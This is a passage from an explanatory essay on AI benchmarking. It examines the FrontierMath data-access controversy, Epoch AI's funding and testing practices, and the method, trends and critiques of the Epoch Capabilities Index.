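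The held-out set was also a weaker safeguard than Besiroglu's reply suggested. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. The Decoder reported that Glazer believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI would receive the 50 problems without their solutions. OpenAI could therefore still study the questions.

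Fifty held-out problems are also too few to detect a modest advantage. If a model would normally solve 25% of both the held-out problems and the other 250, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 6.7 points. Only a gap of 13 points or more would be good evidence that the model had benefited from OpenAI's access. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, for which Epoch AI says it held out only 20 of the 50 original problems.

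Branford and Kraft go too far in arguing that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking and that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". OpenAI's access is a good reason to be careful with its own FrontierMath scores, but it does not affect a comparison between Google's and Anthropic's models, or any score on GPQA Diamond. There is also no direct evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The released o3 got only about 10% on a set for which OpenAI had most of the solutions, which would be surprising if it had learned them. Anthropic had no such access, yet by June 2026 its Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the hardest problems, so any advantage OpenAI may have gained was not enough to keep it in the lead.

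Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. It also said it would keep ownership of later benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them. Access to FrontierMath remains unequal, and Our World in Data, a public statistics site, publishes Epoch's data with a notice that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

### Who pays for Epoch's work

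Epoch is a non-profit funded mostly by donations. Its *Funders* page lists gifts of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, has given about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $47.8 million is about 96% of all the donations for which the page gives an amount. Epoch therefore depends heavily on a single donor, but that donor does not sell AI models.

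Epoch also works for the companies whose models it ranks. The page lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic, and several projects for OpenAI, but gives no amounts. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The estimate is rough, but it suggests the commission mattered financially to Epoch at the time, since Coefficient Giving's April 2024 grant was $4.1 million.

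OpenAI's projects include a FrontierMath data audit in 2026, the year Epoch corrected the benchmark. The corrections barely changed the ranking of models, so they did not obviously favour OpenAI.

Google DeepMind supported the research behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's single scale of general capability, and its researchers helped develop the method, even though the index ranks Google DeepMind's own models. Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product, to which it holds full rights. The results show no obvious sign of favouritism. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ranked first on the index when it came out.

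Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners, and it has committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access. Having several rival clients gives it less reason to favour any one of them. A bias in favour of all of them would be harder to notice, because they all benefit when AI looks capable. Epoch has a small financial interest in this too, since it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Outsiders can check Epoch's public logs for such a bias, but the logs cover little of FrontierMath.

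### Testing before and after release

Epoch does much of its testing after a model's release, when it can use the same product as any customer. This is how it found that the released o3 scored far below the 25% claimed in December, but by then that figure had circulated for four months. Tests after release also come too late to influence the decision to release a model, and they cannot cover models that a company does not release.

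Developers sometimes give Epoch earlier access. OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra for the launch of FrontierMath Erdős. In another case from 2026, Epoch AI and METR tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to see how well it could work on its own, and Anthropic used their findings in its risk assessment. Anthropic did not make the model generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, so testers who relied on public access could not have examined it.

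Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reports that President Trump signed an order in 2026 asking companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before public release.

However, early testers depend on the developer's cooperation and may not see the final product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5 blocked attempts to misuse it for cyberattacks, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's own tests.

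A more ambitious proposal is for independent auditors to produce the benchmark scores in release announcements. A company would give an auditor access to the model at least a week before release and name the benchmarks it wanted, and the auditor would publish the results on launch day. If the company preferred its own scaffold, the auditor would report the score from that scaffold next to one from a standard scaffold. Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings since 1997, is a precedent. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings help to sell cars.

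Under such a system, readers might have seen both 76% and 68% for GPT-5.1 on the day it came out, with an explanation of the difference. It would have helped less with o3, unless the auditor could also confirm that the version it tested was the one OpenAI later released, which is difficult. Companies could still leave out unflattering benchmarks, since they would choose which ones to run.

The proposal would split the auditor's funding among companies, governments and donors, so that the auditor did not depend on any one of them, and would keep companies off its board. Given what happened with FrontierMath, it would be sensible to also require that the auditor be free to disclose its contracts and that no company it tests own the questions.

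## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale from many benchmarks

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so no single test can compare GPT-4, from March 2023, with the models of late 2026. To allow such comparisons, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates one capability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. It started in 2025 with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

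### From many scores to one number

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope, a, controls how sharply the expected score rises as C increases.

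Epoch's example compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, C − D is 4.6, which gives:

- WeirdML: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.08 × 4.6)) ≈ 59%
- ARC-AGI: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 72%

A model with an ECI of 140 would score about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better, while WeirdML stays useful over a wider range.

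Epoch can compare two models that share no benchmark through other models tested on several. Suppose model X scores 20% on WeirdML and model Y scores 80%, which puts Y about 35 points ahead on the index. On a harder benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, Y scores 20% and model Z scores 80%, which puts Z 13 points above Y and therefore about 48 above X. In practice, the scores are noisy and Epoch does not know the slopes and difficulties in advance, so it estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. It uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power, so the method assumes no trend over time.

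The benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so these values do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

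### Which scores count

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and shows that 264 models have a score. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on self-reported scores for the other 14. The index therefore mixes results from different test settings, and some of the self-reported scores may be cherry-picked, though Epoch's own runs and the independent leaderboards reduce this bias.

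Before fitting the formula, Epoch corrects scores for guessing and for known errors in a benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing scores 25%, a raw score of 55% becomes (55 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 40%. The audit of FrontierMath found errors in 43% of the original Tier 1 to 3 problems, so Epoch treats 57% as the maximum, and a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. If a model has scores on both the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath, Epoch uses only the score on the corrected version.

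When a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different reasoning effort levels, Epoch uses the highest. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but it probably also favours models that have been tested in many settings, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

A model needs at least four corrected scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI score, because results near the ends of a benchmark's range reveal little about capability. Epoch leaves out models from before 2023 for lack of data.

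### The change of method in 2026

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded, introduced the method. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The fit used least squares, which picks the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty added for extreme values. Epoch later calculated margins of error by repeating the fit on 500 resampled versions of the data.

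In autumn 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian model. It starts with very broad assumptions about each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, then uses the benchmark scores to narrow them to a range of plausible values. An AI model's ECI score is now the average of its range, and the published interval covers the middle 90%. Epoch's index data from 1 September still used the older method.

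The new model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so erratic benchmarks have less influence. It assumes that scores scatter most around 50% and less near the ends:

standard deviation = 2 × s × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's standard deviation when μ is 50%. If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 6 points when μ is 90%.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the change provides better-justified margins of error and direct comparisons between models. The old margins were sometimes strange. In the September data, for example, the Chinese model Qwen3-Max scored 143.8 with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8, which extended above the score of the best model of early February 2026.

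A model's score can also change without any new results for that model, because Epoch refits everything when data come in. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier Epoch analysis and 153.1 in the September data, so differences of a point or less mean little.

### How fast the best models are improving

Epoch AI estimates that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. It drew a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release and another through the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. It counted every model after GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, as a reasoning model. Some of the record-setters were:

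| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | (anchor) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-4 led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, as Epoch AI noted in July 2026. Claude 3 Opus then overtook it by only 0.3 points. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro was also well within the margins of error, so it is less certain which models held the record than that scores rose overall.

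In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The trend line from the September data gives about 168 for November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of that range. The change in method could explain part of the difference.

There is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

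The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train for better results. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

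It is less clear that reasoning models caused the acceleration. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, put the change in April 2024, five months before o1-mini, with scores rising about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after. Ho and colleagues also found an acceleration around then, but on simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely reported one 38% of the time on average.

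### Other uses, and Anthropic's version

Ho and colleagues also used their capability scores to estimate how quickly AI training is becoming more efficient. They assumed that capability depends on training compute, F, as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from more computing power and b is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computing power needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 each year. This estimate is very uncertain, since results for individual families ranged from almost no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction.

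Anthropic adapted Epoch's code to build its own index, the AECI, and reports results from it in its system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. According to notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* and *Epoch AI*, the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's because few results connect the internal and public data.

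Anthropic uses the index to look for sudden acceleration. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, as quoted in a comment under the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two*, put the earlier trend at about 13.6 AECI points a year. The new model was about 1 point above that trend, within the margin of error.

By late 2026 the trend had sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on the AECI had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence. For capabilities more broadly, it estimated that the pace had doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

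Such figures can now affect company policy. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed if overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Epoch's public scores allow a rough comparison. The record score rose about 13 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and about 18 points a year from then to Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates also suggest an acceleration, but a smaller one, and the individual scores have wide margins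 of error.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the two indexes differ because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch's. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding skills matter more for automating AI research. That preference is reasonable for this question, but Epoch's index has the advantage of data anyone can inspect.

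### Is there one general capability?

A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI tested this with rank correlations, which equal 1 if two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

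These correlations partly reflect the range of models in the data. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so benchmarks with scores from many years of models will correlate with each other. The correlations are therefore stronger evidence that AI has improved broadly than that one skill explains the differences between models released in the same month.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for differences between models that a single score misses. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then further combinations that explain the rest. The leading combination gave positive weight to all the main benchmarks and explained about half the variation. Another, only borderline significant, picked out models good at agentic tasks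 but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that best fitted this profile were all versions of Claude, so Burnham named it "Claudiness".

Burnham considered two explanations for the general pattern. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may work separately on many abilities and raise them all at once. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. Claudiness is weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become equally good at mathematics. If the second explanation is right, progress in areas that developers neglect could be much slower than forecasts based on the index suggest.

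Epoch has since built separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. For each index, Epoch keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates models' capabilities using only that field's benchmarks. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. These indexes cannot show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in programming, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

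In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirmed the earlier pattern but found it fading in mathematics, where Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. A month later, Fable 5 took the lead on FrontierMath. The weakness was therefore temporary, and a model's profile may depend a good deal on what its developer is working on at the time.

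A general score can also hide large gaps between groups of models. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, found a much larger gap in October. It gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten problems, and thirty experts graded the anonymised answers. The best system solved nine, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without extra software solved seven, and a system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, solved none.

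The reviewers judged the Kimi K3 system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025. In Epoch's September data, however, Kimi K3 scores higher, at 157.3 against 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro, although their margins of error overlap. Ten problems and one open-weight system are too few to measure the gap precisely, but a score of zero makes a lag of only a few months in this field unlikely. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index may also understate the general gap, because there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tailor them more aggressively to benchmarks.

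### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the index, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Claims about the speed of progress depend on this, because if points near 160 are easier to gain than points near 130, the top score could rise faster without any real acceleration.

The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most benchmark scores have no natural unit. Designers choose which tasks to include and how to weight them, and these choices stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. A jump of 20 percentage points on FrontierMath might reflect a broad improvement in mathematics, or one new skill that lets a model solve 60 similar problems. On this view, scores can roughly rank models but cannot show whether progress is speeding up.

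Combining benchmarks may not solve the problem. The essay suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth only about three independent ones, because similar pressures shape them all. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which is that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers stayed the same.

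The ECI formula also assumes that a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. This follows from the formula's S-shaped curve, which Ho and colleagues chose largely for simplicity. A different S-shaped curve could keep the models in much the same order but change the distances between them.

Epoch replies that the slope of the trend means nothing by itself, but a change in slope still indicates faster or slower progress. This is true only if a point is the same size everywhere on the scale, which is disputed. Epoch's comparison with IQ doesn't show that it is, because the size of an IQ point also depends on how the test's designers construct the scale.

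A better reply is to compare the index with a measure in real units, such as METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of task AI can handle. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. When the index started, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year. Linear growth in the index can therefore correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon, so it is not evidence that the effects of AI will grow steadily.

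The time horizon also supports the claim that progress accelerated in 2024, although it is not fully independent evidence, since METR's results are now among the index's 59 benchmarks. The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put it at 90% on the ECI but only 40% on the time horizon. Epoch's April 2026 report, which used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, found that progress became roughly two to three times as fast on both measures.
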